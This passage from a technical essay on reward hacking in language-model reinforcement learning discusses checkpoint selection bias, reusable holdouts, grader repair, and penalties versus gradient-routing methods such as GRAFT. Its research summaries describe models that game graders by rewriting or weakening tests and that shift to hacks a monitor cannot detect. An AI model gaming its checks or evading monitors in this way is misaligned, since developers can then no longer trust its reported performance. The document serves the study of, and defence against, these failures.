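on average. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the average overstatement is 0.056. Comparing 1,000 combinations of checkpoints and settings raises the limit to 0.11.

Scoring the selected checkpoint on fresh prompts removes this inflation but not the grader's errors. If the held-out grader overrates a confident tone, picking the highest score favours checkpoints that sound confident, and the same grader will overrate them on the fresh prompts too. The final check therefore needs anchor labels or a grader that was not used to select the checkpoint.

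Selecting a checkpoint with a grader still exerts much weaker pressure than training against it. Choosing one of 20 checkpoints passes on at most 4.3 bits of information about the grader, whereas a run of 300 steps with 256 answers each uses 76,800 scores. A developer can reasonably use a held-out grader to decide when to stop training, as long as they don't then report its score as independent evidence.

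### Does a reusable holdout help?

Statisticians have a similar problem when they test one idea after another on the same data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*, which limits what each question reveals about the held-out data.

For checkpoints, the method uses an open set of prompts and a protected set. When the developer asks for a checkpoint's average score, a program compares the averages on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the open average, which reveals very little about the protected prompts. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the protected average with added noise and counts that answer towards a fixed limit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of misleading ideas the method can handle grows only with the square of the holdout's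 size.

Part of the guarantee depends on how briefly the exchange between the analyst and the protected data can be described, and the same reasoning applies to training runs. If the exchange can have only M different outcomes and everything else is fixed, the developer can end up with at most M different checkpoints, so the search bound applies with M in place of K. If a program makes 20 checks, reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", and stops the run at the first alarm, there are 21 possible outcomes and the limit is again about 0.07. If the developer changes the settings after each verdict and continues the run, there are 2²⁰ possible outcomes and the limit rises to 0.16.

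The guarantee only partly fits this use. It covers the average over the distribution that the prompts came from, so the developer can be confident that a checkpoint's held-out score would be similar on new prompts of the same kind. It doesn't establish whether the held-out grader is right. A policy that has found a trick the grader rewards would score well on both sets of prompts, and the program would report no discrepancy.

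### Stopping, rolling back and repairing

Once a developer has confirmed a hack, the simplest response is to stop training and keep a checkpoint from before the hack began. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weaker judge, that would have meant stopping at step 200. The run then yields no further gains, so stopping makes most sense when the policy is already good enough.

Rolling back and continuing training requires an earlier checkpoint than the plot suggests. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, a pattern had earned 234 to 804 rewards before its onset became visible, so a checkpoint saved just before the onset already produces that pattern more often than the original policy did. If the reward isn't changed as well, the model would probably learn the same hack again.

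Repairing the grader addresses the cause. Hacking fell sharply after OpenAI's staff fixed the two bugs that Baker and colleagues describe. But a repair may only redirect the policy. When Lyu and colleagues made the judge reject the leading pattern in two runs, another pattern took over only 10 steps later than the first had in one run and 20 steps later in the other. The developer should recalculate the exposures after every repair.

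Repairs also select slightly for hacks that the monitor misses, because a developer fixes only the ones it finds. Baker and colleagues raise this concern but found no evidence of it in practice. Restarting whole runs has the same effect. Suppose half of all runs end in a hack, and the held-out grader flags 80% of those and no honest ones. If the developer discards every flagged run and tries again, the share of accepted runs that end in a hack falls from 50% to 17%, but all the remaining hacks are ones the grader can't detect.

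### Penalising the hack or confining it

Penalizing detected hacks works well if the detector is reliable. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses arithmetic puzzles in which the model returns both a solution and the test for it, so it can cheat by rewriting the test. Penalties brought hacking below 20% and preserved performance on the real task. Inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction to exploit the loophole during training and removes it afterwards, suppressed hacking faster but reduced performance somewhat. Removing hacks from the earlier fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout. All these remedies required some access to the true reward or some knowledge of whether an answer was a hack.

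If a detector recognises only some hacks, penalising the ones it finds can teach the policy to use the others. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, trained Qwen3-8B on the same puzzles with a monitor that could detect only trivial replacement tests. When detected hacks were penalised, the policy stopped using trivial tests but removed a rule from the test in about 26% of its answers, and the monitor would have counted none of these as hacks.

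Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward alone and uses the monitor to decide which parameters learn from an answer. It builds on *gradient routing*, a technique that Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced to confine what a network learns from chosen data to chosen parameters. GRAFT works as follows:

1. Add two small adapters to the frozen base model, one to keep and one to discard.
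2. Let the policy write answers with both adapters switched on.
3. If the monitor flags an answer, update only the adapter to be discarded, at double strength. Otherwise update both.
4. Alongside this, train the model with only the first adapter on tasks that offer no opportunity to cheat.
5. After training, delete the second adapter.

A flagged answer keeps its full reward, so the policy gains nothing by disguising a hack. During training, Qwen3-8B used trivial tests in up to 38% of its answers. After the researchers deleted the second adapter, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model's puzzle solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the base model's. Without the routing in step 3, deleting an adapter still left hacks in roughly 22% of answers.

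This also removes hacks the monitor can't detect, even though those hacks update both adapters. Ward and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. A policy that already earns full reward from a detectable hack gains little by finding another. The second adapter may make undetected hacks likely too, so that training on them produces smaller updates. It may also absorb most of each update because it already contains the relevant features. The first reason fits the Qwen3-8B runs, where the undetectable hacks never became common, but the evidence for the other two is weak.

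GRAFT also reduced hacking more than any other method in six toy tasks with a 135-million-parameter model. In one, the policy earned a bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed", and the monitor flagged every such word except "indeed". A penalty led the policy to write "indeed" consistently. But GRAFT often did worse than a penalty on the task itself. If the policy produces only hacks, it has no good answers to learn from, and useful skills can end up in the adapter that the developer deletes.

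In the largest test, Qwen3-32B was trained to imitate recorded programming sessions. Half of the sessions contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labeled. When prompted to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated about 30% of the time. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and GRAFT was not clearly better than the others. The test used one run per method and no reinforcement learning.

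The method is still unproven for a panel of LLM judges. The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, single answers instead of long tasks, and simple programmed monitors with known blind spots. Ward and colleagues also chose tasks in which penalties were known to fail. Routing also needs labelled hacks. The blog post *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* reports that a version without them suppressed only about 63% of hacking.

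Penalties are better for a hack that an exact check can identify, such as an edited test file, because the policy can't disguise it. Routing is better for a monitor with blind spots, if the developer installs the adapters before the hack becomes established. Ward and colleagues point out that a developer with several monitors can use some for penalties and others for routing. At least one monitor should be used for neither, because a monitor used for routing determines which parameters learn and so is also part of the training.
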